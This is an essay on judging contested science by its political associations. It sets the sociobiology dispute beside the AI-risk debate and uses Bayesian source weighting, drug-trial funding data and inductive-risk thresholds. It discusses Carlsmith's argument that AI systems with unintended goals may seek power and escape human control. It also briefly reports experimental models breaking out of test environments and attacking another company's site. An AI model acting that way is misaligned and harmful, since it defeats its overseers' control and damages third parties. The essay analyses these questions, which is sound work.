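# How AI safety arguments are received as political, and whether disputes over contested science subside

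## What it means to receive a scientific claim as political

People often judge a scientific claim by the political programme it seems to serve, meaning the policies or social aims of a party, movement or interest group. They ask who made the claim, who paid for the research, and what will happen if the public believes it. They have judged research on heredity, smoking and climate change this way, and more recently they have done the same with arguments that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, in particular by escaping human control.

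Sociobiology is the study of social behaviour, including human behaviour, as a product of evolution. In November 1975, soon after the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson published a book on the subject, sixteen academics, teachers, doctors and students from the Boston area published a letter titled *Against “Sociobiology”* (Allen, Beckwith and colleagues, 1975). They placed sociobiology in a line of theories that they said had helped to produce American sterilization laws and the eugenics policies that led to the Nazi gas chambers. Eugenics was the attempt to improve a population's heredity by controlling who has children, and several governments wrote it into law in the early twentieth century.

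In a series of six social media posts on 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity. He called it a hoax wilder than the "Global Warming Scam", RTL Today reported in *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). In another post, printed by the Hindustan Times in *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he described those who warn about AI as "the same people" who had warned about climate change, and hinted that they worked for enemies of the United States.

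The 1975 signers wrote from the left and the president from the right, but both asked their readers to judge a claim by the people and ideas associated with it. The signers also gave five numbered objections to Wilson's reasoning, which take some care to separate from the rest of the letter.

### Claim, policy and promoter

Someone who hears that AI could escape human control usually encounters three things together: a factual claim about what AI systems may do, a policy that speakers base on that claim (such as legal limits on AI companies), and the people who promote the claim. In September 2026, those people included the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, three of the companies building the most advanced systems.

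A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told reporters that nobody can really trust what "these self-interested billionaires" say, but also that the technology they are building is dangerous. Greer therefore wants strict regulation. The companies would prefer to regulate themselves, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, trusts the executives no more than Greer does, but thinks the claim owes more to the Terminator films than to facts. He says it distracts lawmakers from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He too wants the companies regulated. So two people can support the same policy and distrust the claim's promoters,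 yet disagree about whether the claim is true.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes the claim's best-known defenders as pioneers of the field and leading scholars, but argues that their main arguments fail. Someone could also believe the claim but oppose the policy, perhaps because a slowdown in one country would let less careful developers in another take the lead.

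Wilson himself distinguished his scientific claims from policy. In his reply to the letter, which The New York Review of Books printed a month later, he warned against concluding that "what is, should be", and wrote that a genetic bias cannot justify continuing a practice. Allen and colleagues had already argued that the two were not so separate, because Wilson sorted behaviour into adaptive and maladaptive by his own preferences and so made politics part of the science. Provided the critic can point to the step where the preference enters, this kind of objection is fair and applies to the claim itself, not only to its uses.

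There is some evidence that people let their view of a remedy decide whether they believe in the problem. Three of the four studies in *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) dealt with environmental science and suggested that Republicans' doubts came partly from a clash between their values and the remedies most often proposed. In the fourth, on crime, supporters of gun control showed a similar kind of doubt. One study is weak evidence that the left does this as readily as the right, but the mechanism is not obviously specific to either party.

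### The AI risk argument

"AI could escape human control" is too loose a sentence to argue about. The version that philosophers most often discuss comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who set it out in six premises. Five will do here:

1. Companies are building AI systems that make and carry out plans, and they have strong incentives to make these systems more capable. (Fact)
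2. Some of these systems will outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. (Forecast)
3. Training sometimes gives a system goals that its developers did not intend, and they have no reliable way of detecting this. (Fact about present methods)
4. Some systems with unintended goals will seek power over people, since power helps with almost any goal, and people will fail to stop them before losing control for good. (Forecast)
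5. Losing control for good would be a catastrophe. (Value)

The labels describe the premises as they stood in 2021, when it was still a forecast that companies would build capable planning systems at all. The list also contains no policy. An argument from these premises to a pause, a licence or a treaty must also show that the measure would work and be worth its drawbacks, and people who agree on all five premises can disagree about that.

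Carlsmith gave each of his premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied them. Moderate doubts about individual premises add up, so four premises at 80 per cent each give only about 41 per cent for the whole argument. In 2021 he estimated the probability of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at roughly 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He called the figure subjective and highly unstable. Even so, critics can dispute a particular premise, which they cannot do with a general mood of alarm.

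Some critics do attack the value premise, and no experiment could settle that dispute. As Thorstad notes, a philosopher might hold that a future without humans would not be a catastrophe, because our successors might be wiser than we are or because adding happy lives does not make the world better.

Other disagreements are about what words mean. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI risk into premises and labels each one factual, evaluative or definitional. The investor Marc Andreessen holds that warnings of AI destroying humanity are speculation, not science. Broken down this way, his argument relies on a definition (claims that nobody can test are not science) and a standard (extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof), as well as assertions about the warnings themselves. Two people could agree on everything AI systems have done so far and still disagree about what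 counts as science.

### Objections to the source, the use and the evidence

An association objection points to who makes a claim, who pays for it, or which cause people link it with, as Trump's remark about "the same people" does. Wilson (1976), himself a target of such objections, wrote that critics label the scientist they consider guilty and tie him to "past deeds that all decent persons will find repellent". Critics of AI risk arguments can find many associations to point to. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The movement is also a large funder of AI safety work, so a good deal of the research on whether AI is dangerous depends on donors who already think it may be.

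A misuse objection holds that accepting a claim would help a harmful policy, whether or not the claim is true. Many of the 1975 signers wrote to The New York Review of Books again three years later. They complained that a reviewer of Wilson's next book had dealt with its philosophy and neglected the social and political issues, and they recalled their concern about how others were likely to use such ideas. But they also called the ideas "pseudo-scientific", which is a different complaint because it would apply even if nobody ever used them.

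That last complaint is an ordinary objection to the evidence, and the 1975 letter makes several. Wilson had written of genes for conformity and spite, and Allen and colleagues answered that there was no evidence such genes exist. He had also relied on a "multiplier effect" to explain how small genetic changes could produce rapid social change, and they answered that he gave no grounds for it. A reader can check both points without knowing either side's politics.

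One way to tell these kinds of objection apart is to imagine the same claim, with the same data behind it, in different circumstances. If it came from a stranger with no money or cause at stake, an objection based on association would no longer apply. If nobody could use it to do harm, an objection based on misuse would no longer apply. An objection to the evidence would still apply in either case.

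Thorstad's case against the AI risk argument easily survives them. He does not dispute that power is useful for many goals. He points out that money would help with many of his own, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that AI systems would actually pursue power, and would do so to the point of disempowering everyone. Thorstad's evidence is weaker when he reports that a chatbot, GPT-4o, refused his suggestion of giving people tumours to speed up cancer research, because what a system says it would do is poor evidence of what it will do.

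Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, make much the same point about tests in general, and advise regulators to rely on observed behaviour over self-report. They graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including deception and self-replication. For each study, they asked whether the test measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. None of the studies did well on the last question. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase they apply to the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They looked only at models up to mid-2025, before OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their test environments and attacked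 another company's site. Three of the six researchers, including the lead author, list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI risk. Someone could dismiss the paper for that reason, but readers can still check its grades for each study.

Speakers switch between the kinds. The day after the president's posts, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that by "hoax" Trump meant that people are not all going to be dead in ten years. That turns an accusation into a forecast, which people can argue about. The forecast is also easy to defend, since the AI risk argument does not depend on everyone dying within ten years.

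### Intellectual and politicized scepticism

Baum (2018) made an early attempt to draw these lines for AI by distinguishing intellectual from politicized scepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Intellectual scepticism aims to understand the question better. Politicized scepticism is voiced in public for another purpose, such as protecting profits or preventing regulation. Baum's model for politicized scepticism was the tobacco industry, which set up a research committee in 1954 so that the link between smoking and cancer would still seem open to debate.

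The distinction is hard to apply because it depends on the speaker's aims. Baum conceded that one remark can serve both purposes, and that political pressures can shape a sincere doubt without the doubter noticing. The clearest cases have documentary evidence, as when ExxonMobil expressed far more doubt about climate change in its advertisements than in its internal documents. For AI, Baum had only hints of political motives. Researchers might want to protect their field's funding from another collapse of inflated hopes, and the head of Facebook might prefer the public to think of software as harmless, though Baum acknowledged that the suggestion about Facebook may be conjecture.

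Baum judged in 2018 that nobody had yet politicized doubt about superintelligence on anything like the scale of tobacco. The sharpest personal attack he could find was a quotation likening the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, and the AI researcher who had used it apologized. Eight years later Trump was calling opponents of AI traitors. The tobacco model, in which companies supplied the doubt, does not fit this dispute, because heads of AI companies were now asking for a slowdown and the president was the one supplying it. Kayser-Bril makes the opposite complaint to Baum's, accusing the industry of politicizing the alarm. Anyone who uses Baum's distinction to count motives against doubters should count them against alarmists too.

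Receiving a claim as political also does not show whether it is true, since a lobbyist can be right. Baum insisted that political aims do not destroy the merits of an inquiry, and he was careful not to say which beliefs about superintelligence were correct.

### Whether the objections are sound, and whether the disputes end

An objection can prolong a dispute over a claim even if it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. If people reject a claim because of who promotes it, a better experiment will not persuade them, and they may keep rejecting it for as long as the promoter stays in politics. A dispute can also subside because its leading figures retire or the policy drops off the agenda, even though the evidence has not changed. Anyone treating the end of a dispute as a verdict on the claim therefore needs to know what sustained the dispute.

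Allen and colleagues gave a political explanation for why the dispute does not end. They wrote that theories tracing social behaviour to biology had kept coming back, despite strong scientific arguments against them, because such theories justify the privileges of class, race and sex. They offered this as grounds for distrusting the latest theory. But either side can argue this way without reading Wilson's book. Wilson called their letter "openly partisan", and his supporters could just as well say that the opposition keeps coming back because it serves a political programme of its own.

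AI poses a further difficulty because so much of the argument consists of forecasts. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his premises confirmed or refuted. But if the premises are true, the catastrophe itself would confirm them. People who would rather wait for the argument to settle before acting need some idea of how long such arguments last and what usually ends them.

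## When a claim's associations are evidence against it

Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists of the period were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer. Much later, when Western governments considered similar bans, the tobacco industry publicized the Nazi connection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who tells the story in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), points out that the evidence against smoking would be just as overwhelming if the Nazi party had never existed. Still, most people would rightly want to know whether a tobacco company had paid for a study that found cigarettes harmless.

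Both are association objections. Written out in full, an objection of this kind has four steps:

1. The claim comes from group G, or serves its interests.
2. G would promote the claim whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that G promotes it gives little reason to believe it.
4. So the claim is probably false.

Steps 1 and 2 are statements about the group, and a critic can support them with evidence, such as internal documents or a record of promoting things that turned out to be false. If both are true, step 3 follows. Step 4, though, is like hearing a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast and concluding that there is no fire. The alarm is a poor guide to whether there is a fire, but that is no reason to think there isn't one. The reminder about the Nazis fails at an earlier step, because nobody was relying on the Nazis' word.

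Step 4 on its own is the genetic fallacy, which is inferring that a claim is false solely from where it came from. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, dates the usual diagnosis to at least 1938, when the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated how people arrive at a belief (its discovery) from the grounds they can give for it (its justification). Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive does not make the position wrong. Klement argues that a bad origin would show a belief to be false only if it were "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs more often than true ones. Most bad ways of forming beliefs are merely unreliable, like a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes or no at random and so is right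 half the time.

When a source is worthless, the chance that its claim is true depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. The toy is right half the time overall, but if its answer is that a lottery ticket will win, that answer is almost certainly wrong, but only because tickets hardly ever win.

### What an interested speaker's word is worth

Bayes' rule is a probability theorem for calculating how much new evidence should change a belief. It uses three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand (the prior), how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Here the evidence is that somebody asserts the claim.

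Among 100 claims that each look 20 per cent likely to be true, about 20 are true and 80 are false. If a speaker who gains nothing either way asserts 90 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, that speaker asserts 18 true claims and 8 false ones. A listener should therefore think that any claim this speaker asserts is 18/26, or 69 per cent, likely to be true.

An interested speaker also asserts 90 per cent of the true claims, but adds 60 per cent of the false ones because they are useful. That makes 18 of the 20 true claims and 48 of the 80 false ones, so the listener's belief should rise only to 18/66, or 27 per cent.

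In general, if the prior is p, and the speaker asserts the claim with probability a if it is true and b if it is false, the listener's belief afterwards should be pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). With a prior of 20 per cent, this gives:

| Speaker | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| Interested | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Says it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
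| Wrong more often than chance | 0.3 | 0.6 | 11% |

A listener who took a speaker for impartial, and then learns that the speaker is on somebody's payroll, should drop from 69 per cent confidence in the claim to 27. The size of that drop may be why such news feels like a refutation. But 27 per cent is still above the 20 per cent the listener started with, so the speaker's word still counts slightly in the claim's favour. The claim is "probably false" at 27 per cent, but it was already probably false at 20, before the speaker said anything. A critic who reaches step 4 therefore needs a separate reason for starting low, and the conclusion depends on that reason rather than on who pays the speaker.

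In real cases, it is hard to estimate how likely a group would be to make the same claim if it were false. Cofnas, Carl and Woodley of Menie (2018) faced this difficulty in *Larregue's Critique of Cofnas et al. (2017)*, where they defended their view that American social scientists distort research for liberal causes. They wrote that prominent scientific organizations had taken the liberal side in every recent policy debate they had entered. An organization could have that record because it takes the liberal side regardless of the evidence, or because the research favoured that side each time. Telling these apart requires comparing what the organization said with what the research found. Cofnas and colleagues said they had given examples of this, and their critic, Larregue, said they had cherry-picked them. Larregue also objected that a fund once active in the American eugenics movement had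 paid for work by conservative researchers. They answered that a funder's agenda does not make the research activism. Each side accused the other of confusing how a claim originates with whether it is justified.

Ordinary people seem to weigh sources roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, gave 97 school students short dialogues in which, for example, one character says a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. The character mentions either one experiment or fifty, and has read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the other character should be. Both the journal and the larger number of experiments raised their ratings, and the two together raised them most. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, ran three experiments on a kind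 of ad hominem argument (one that attacks whoever holds a view), and people's judgements again responded to the probabilities that matter under Bayes' rule.

Hahn and colleagues showed that doubt about a source also limits how far any amount of evidence from it can raise a belief. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the email's author would report fifty clean experiments whatever had happened, and that otherwise the report is infallible. The email can then raise a 20 per cent belief only to 38 per cent, and reporting five hundred experiments would raise it no further.

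### Sources that push belief below the prior

An association counts against a claim only in the last row of the table, where the speaker asserts false claims more readily than true ones. Hearing such a speaker make a claim makes it less likely to be true. Klement thinks such sources are rare, and gives the example of teenagers determined to disagree with everything their parents believe. Another example would be a company that pays for reassuring advertisements mainly when its own tests look bad. To put a group in this category, a critic would have to show that it makes the claim more often when the claim is false, not just that it gains from the claim.

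Selective reporting is the more common problem, and it can occur without any false statements. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007), who is better known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie but does not require him to mention everything he knows.

Suppose a drug that works gets a favourable result in 80 per cent of trials, a drug that does not work gets one in 20 per cent, and the prior is again 20 per cent. If a company runs only one trial and reports a favourable result, belief that the drug works should rise to 50 per cent. If it runs four independent trials and announces a favourable one if it has any, the announcement should raise belief only to 30 per cent, because a useless drug has a 59 per cent chance of at least one favourable result in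 four. If the company would have announced every favourable result from the four trials but announces just one, the other three must have been unfavourable. The announcement, though true and favourable to the drug, should then lower belief to less than 2 per cent.

In a comment beneath the essay, Yudkowsky describes the same pattern in conversation. The listener's belief should rise as the arguer makes each point, then drop sharply when he stops, because the listener now knows there are no more points. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, a note on Gwern.net, suggests that this may explain some apparent stubbornness. People who hear a weak argument against their view, and assume it is the best their opponents have, can reasonably become more confident in their view.

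### Funding and the results of drug trials

Drug research offers some of the best measurements of how financial interests affect results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers, found that studies sponsored by a product's maker reported favourable effectiveness results 27 per cent more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 34 per cent more often. These figures do not prove bias, because companies may choose to test the drugs that work best.

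Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, got round this by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing it with its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of those, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the others in its trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was a sponsor, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35.

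Most of the difference seems to arise because some trials were never published. Differences in dosage, length or the kinds of patients enrolled explained almost none of it, though Oostrom could not observe every feature of a trial's design. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, whereas for other trials the result hardly affected publication. Oostrom estimated that including the unpublished trials would remove between half and nine-tenths of the difference, but this estimate depends on strong assumptions about what those trials found. The difference also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Other rules on openness changed in the same years, so registration may not explain all of the decline.

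This is good evidence for step 3 and poor evidence for step 4. Someone who knows only that a drug's maker paid for the trial should cut the reported advantage by about half, which still leaves the other half. There is also no standard discount that applies to other fields. Most of the trials Oostrom studied were of antidepressants, and for antipsychotics alone the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

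### When the argument is open to inspection

It does not matter how someone came to believe that there is no largest prime number. They may have been drunk at the time, as Boudry says, or had a Nazi for a maths teacher. Anyone who has the proof can check it without having to trust its author.

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) extends this to arguments that fall short of proof. A famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a sensible listener believes the geologist. Then both give full, equally good technical cases, and the references check out. The geologist now has at most a slight advantage, because expertise was a sign that good reasons probably existed, and the listener can now see the reasons directly.

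The same thing happens with a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. Someone who knows only that it is night has some reason to expect a slippery pavement, but if they can see whether the sprinkler is on, knowing the hour doesn't help. For an argument and its source, the rule is P(true | argument, source) = P(true | argument). It applies to bad sources as well as good ones, so a critic who has the whole argument can learn little more from who wrote it.

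This advice stops working when the listener cannot follow the steps, because the argument is then just another assertion by the same speaker. Listeners are also bad at telling whether they have understood. One reader of the essay commented in 2024 that the audiences of popular cranks tend to think they understand the technical arguments when they do not. Yudkowsky said the advice fails for climate change, which involves so many observations that a layperson does better to choose which authority to trust.

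Inspection also fails when the speaker has left something out. Yudkowsky conceded that a good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and that hearing the argument does not make up for lacking that knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson objected that few people ever give a full technical case, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Omissions also mattered in the drug trials. Cochrane's reviewers found that industry trials were no worse than others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. A careful reader could have checked each published trial and found nothing wrong, because much of the bias lay in the trials that were missing.

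Any reader can test whether the conclusion of Carlsmith's argument about AI follows from its premises, and his employer has no bearing on that. But his estimate of 5 per cent rests on judgements that no reader can fully retrace, so it is reasonable to ask about his background and funders when assessing it.

### When an industry asks for regulation

People usually promote claims that suit them, so a claim that seems to hurt the speaker attracts attention. If a tobacco executive had said in 1955 that cigarettes cause cancer, few people would have suspected a commercial motive. When the heads of AI companies warn that their technology is dangerous and ask governments to restrain it, some listeners take this as a similar admission, while others suspect a business strategy. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, includes the suspicion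 that companies talk up the danger to attract investment or to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written in its favour. Rules that are expensive to follow can keep out smaller rivals.

These readings imply different chances that the leaders would ask for regulation if there were no serious danger. Assume again that the prior probability of serious danger is 20 per cent, and that the leaders would ask half the time if the danger were real. If the request is an admission against their own interest, they might make it perhaps 10 per cent of the time without the danger, and belief in the danger should rise to 56 per cent. If it is a bid to keep out rivals, they might make it, say, 40 per cent of the time without the danger, and belief should rise only to 24 per cent. A listener who thinks the two readings equally likely should end up at 33 per cent. Even the cynical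 reading leaves belief above 20 per cent, because belief should fall below the prior only if leaders are more likely to ask for regulation when their product is safe.

The comparison with tobacco makes the admission look like stronger evidence than it is. Saying "cigarettes cause cancer" does not praise cigarettes, but saying "our product may become too powerful to control" also tells investors that the product is powerful. Companies also risk very little by asking for a law before anyone has drafted one, and Truthout reported that they would rather regulate themselves. A company would provide stronger evidence if it kept supporting a particular bill that would cost it more than its competitors.

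Taking a stand against one's own interest is good evidence of sincerity, but it does not show that the stand is correct. Klement imagines a politician whose position on gun control costs her campaign contributions, and comments that we might admire her courage but should not infer that she is right. The figure of 56 per cent also assumes that AI executives are good judges of the danger, which their willingness to lose money does not establish.

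### The case for judging sources anyway

Boudry thinks philosophers have been too hard on debunking arguments, which try to undermine a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. At a Ouija séance, people rest their hands on a cup, which slides from letter to letter and spells out messages that seem to come from the dead. Psychologists found that the sitters move the cup themselves, through tiny unconscious muscle movements. This does not prove that ghosts had nothing to do with it, but Boudry asks who would take that possibility seriously. The sitters' belief came from what the philosopher Guy Kahane calls an "off-track" process, one that would have produced the same belief whether or not it was true. Boudry argues that people can call a belief's origin irrelevant only if they have solid independent evidence for the belief, which they lack for many beliefs, including religious ones.

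He is right about the séance, but Bayes' rule shows why the example does not justify step 4. Explaining away the moving cup returns belief in ghosts to what it was before the séance, which for most people is close to zero. Their disbelief comes from that low prior, since the explanation only removes the cup as evidence. If a claim has other evidence behind it, such as the link between smoking and cancer, belief returns to a higher level. Debunking arguments also don't resolve disputes over the prior itself, which are common with forecasts.

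Source criticism is also a fair reply when the other side appealed to sources first. If someone argues that a danger must be real because so many experts believe in it, the argument depends on the facts having convinced those experts. A critic may then explain their belief another way, for instance by arguing that the people who choose to study the danger already feared it. Klement defends such replies, even when they look like clear cases of the genetic fallacy. They can defeat the appeal to expert belief, but they do not show that the danger is unreal.

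The strongest reason for keeping source criticism is that nobody has time to check everything, and knowing who paid for a study helps a reader decide where to look. Oostrom recounts that Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, ran a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort and concluded that it did not work for major depression. A critic mentioned Pfizer's backing, but also pointed out that the patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's staunchest advocates did not claim it would help such people. Pfizer's financial interest was a reason to examine the choice of patients.

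## When possible misuse raises the standard of proof

The fact that a claim could help a harmful policy is no reason to think it false. A milder objection is that the claim needs stronger evidence before anyone relies on it. People reason this way in many ordinary settings. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points out that emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack cases because missing a real heart attack would be far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Doctors and judges are allowing for inductive risk, the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim, weighed by the harm each error would do.

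Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must consider the consequences of error when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to judge whether it is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner asked how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had even thought of the problem in those terms. Douglas recounts that one of them, Hans Bethe, did investigate whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and found the probability to be infinitesimal.

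Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might satisfy a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. Both can use the probability that the batch is safe, but a verdict of safe or unsafe will suit only one of them.

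Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that anyone who reports a hypothesis's probability has accepted a further hypothesis about that probability, and needs strong enough evidence for that too. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, one being that textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

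Douglas defends Rudner by showing that value judgements enter long before anyone calculates a probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancerous risks burdening industry with needless rules, while counting them as healthy risks leaving people exposed to a poison. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

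Even if no scientist can follow Jeffrey's advice perfectly, it helps anyone facing a contested claim to separate how probable the claim is from how probable it would have to be before they acted on it.

### A threshold for acting

The second of these numbers follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of acting on a claim when it is false, and L the cost of ignoring it when it is true:

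| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Act on it | 0 | C |
| Ignore it | L | 0 |

If the claim has probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and ignoring it has an expected cost of pL. Acting is better when (1 − p)C is less than pL, which is the same as saying:

p > C / (C + L)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so making both twice as bad doesn't change it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. In Jeffrey's example, a skater who would mind a soaking as much as he would enjoy skating should try the ice if he thinks it more likely than not to hold.

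Critics of claims about inborn human differences think that acting on a false claim is much worse than failing to act on a true one. Suppose someone claims that members of a disadvantaged group are by nature less suited to some profession, and a government is considering abolishing a training programme for them. Abolishing the programme deprives capable people of careers if the claim is false, while keeping it wastes some money if the claim is true. With C = 9 and L = 1, the threshold is 90 per cent. Even if the claim is 70 per cent likely to be true, abolishing the programme has an expected cost of 2.7, compared with 0.7 for keeping it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher writes in *Constraints on Free Inquiry*, a chapter of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), that many critics of sociobiology argued this way. They said that their concern was with the evidence, and that politics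 was relevant because standards of evidence must rise when the consequences of error are grave.

Advocates of AI precautions use the same rule, but in their case the larger loss comes from failing to act on a real danger. Suppose a safety law causes a loss of 1 whether or not AI is dangerous, and would prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss of 100. If the danger is unreal, passing the law loses 1, so C = 1. If the danger is real, failing to pass the law loses 100 but avoids the loss of 1 from the law itself, so L = 99. The threshold is then 1/100, or 1 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate of roughly 5 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2070 is about five times this threshold, although it would be a low probability for most scientific hypotheses.

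A person can therefore demand 90 per cent in one dispute and 1 per cent in the other without inconsistency. But the figures are invented, and the 1 per cent depends on the law working perfectly. If the law had a one in ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, it would save 10 on average, for a net L of 9, and the threshold would rise to 10 per cent. At Carlsmith's original estimate, the law would no longer be worth passing.

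### What the threshold does not settle

The threshold determines when to act on a claim and has no bearing on how likely the claim is to be true. Someone who thinks a claim about inborn differences is 70 per cent likely to be true, but wants 90 per cent confidence before changing any policy, should still admit to thinking it is probably true. Someone who supports AI precautions because of a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe should not tell the public that catastrophe is likely. Douglas wants scientists to use their values in deciding how much evidence to require, but insists that values "cannot act in place of evidence".

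The threshold also depends on the action, as it did for the vet and the doctor. Even if a critic shows that a government needs 90 per cent confidence to abolish a training programme, it does not follow that a journal needs as much to publish a paper, or a funder to pay for another study. Publishing and funding usually do less damage if the claim is false.

People disagree about the costs themselves, and their politics affect their estimates. *Research on group differences in intelligence* (Cofnas, 2020) argues that social policies may fail if they wrongly assume that all such differences come from the environment. Anyone who thinks this failure would be as harmful as the opposite mistake should set L at 9 as well, which lowers the threshold from 90 to 50 per cent. In the AI case, someone who expects regulation to delay medical advances, or to hand the lead to a less careful country, might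 set C at 33 instead of 1, which raises the threshold from 1 to 25 per cent. People who distrust government will tend to estimate a higher cost of regulation than people who distrust companies. Campbell and Kay's experiments suggested that those who dislike a remedy may also doubt the problem, and they then count the same dislike twice, once in C and again in p.

The rule works badly when a very large loss has a very small probability. If C is 1 and L is a billion, the threshold is about one in a billion. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so an advocate could justify almost any precaution by describing a big enough disaster. An opponent could argue against the precaution in the same way, by imagining how it might cause the disaster. Jeffrey noticed that Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies faith,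 has this form. He readily used the same form for Socrates' view that knowledge is worth seeking even if the search will probably fail. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort, a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it is enough.

But Jeffrey also considered a rule of always guarding against the worst possible outcome, and called it "an unprofitable extreme of caution". He thought such caution was sometimes wise, but admitted he could not say when. An argument for AI precautions that starts from a probability of 5 per cent avoids this difficulty, unless its defender responds to doubts about that figure by saying that one in a million would be enough.

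### Kitcher's case against some research

So far, the rule assumes that people can tell roughly how probable a claim is. Kitcher asks what scientists should do if people cannot. He imagines a society in which some group is worse off, partly because people used to believe its members naturally inferior. Most people now reject that belief in public, but traces of it remain. Researchers then propose to study whether members of the group are naturally less suited to some desirable role. His argument against doing the research has five premises about the society and one about morality:

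1. If people take the evidence to support the hypothesis, they will partly return to the old belief. If they take it to refute the hypothesis, the remaining prejudice will not shrink much further.
2. A return to the old belief would make the group's lives worse, partly because the government would withdraw help. A refutation would bring them no notable benefit.
3. People will think the hypothesis more probable than the most reliable methods would make it.
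4. The evidence will very likely be indecisive, so that reliable methods would put the probability at about 50 per cent.
5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat such evidence as making the hypothesis almost certain.
6. We should not do things that we can expect to harm people who are already worse off than others.

Kitcher concludes from these premises that scientists ought not to do the research. Demanding better evidence would not help. In the example of the training programme, a 50 per cent probability is well below the 90 per cent threshold, but a public that mistakes it for near certainty will think the threshold has been met. The government then abolishes the programme, which has an expected loss of 4.5, compared with 0.5 for keeping it.

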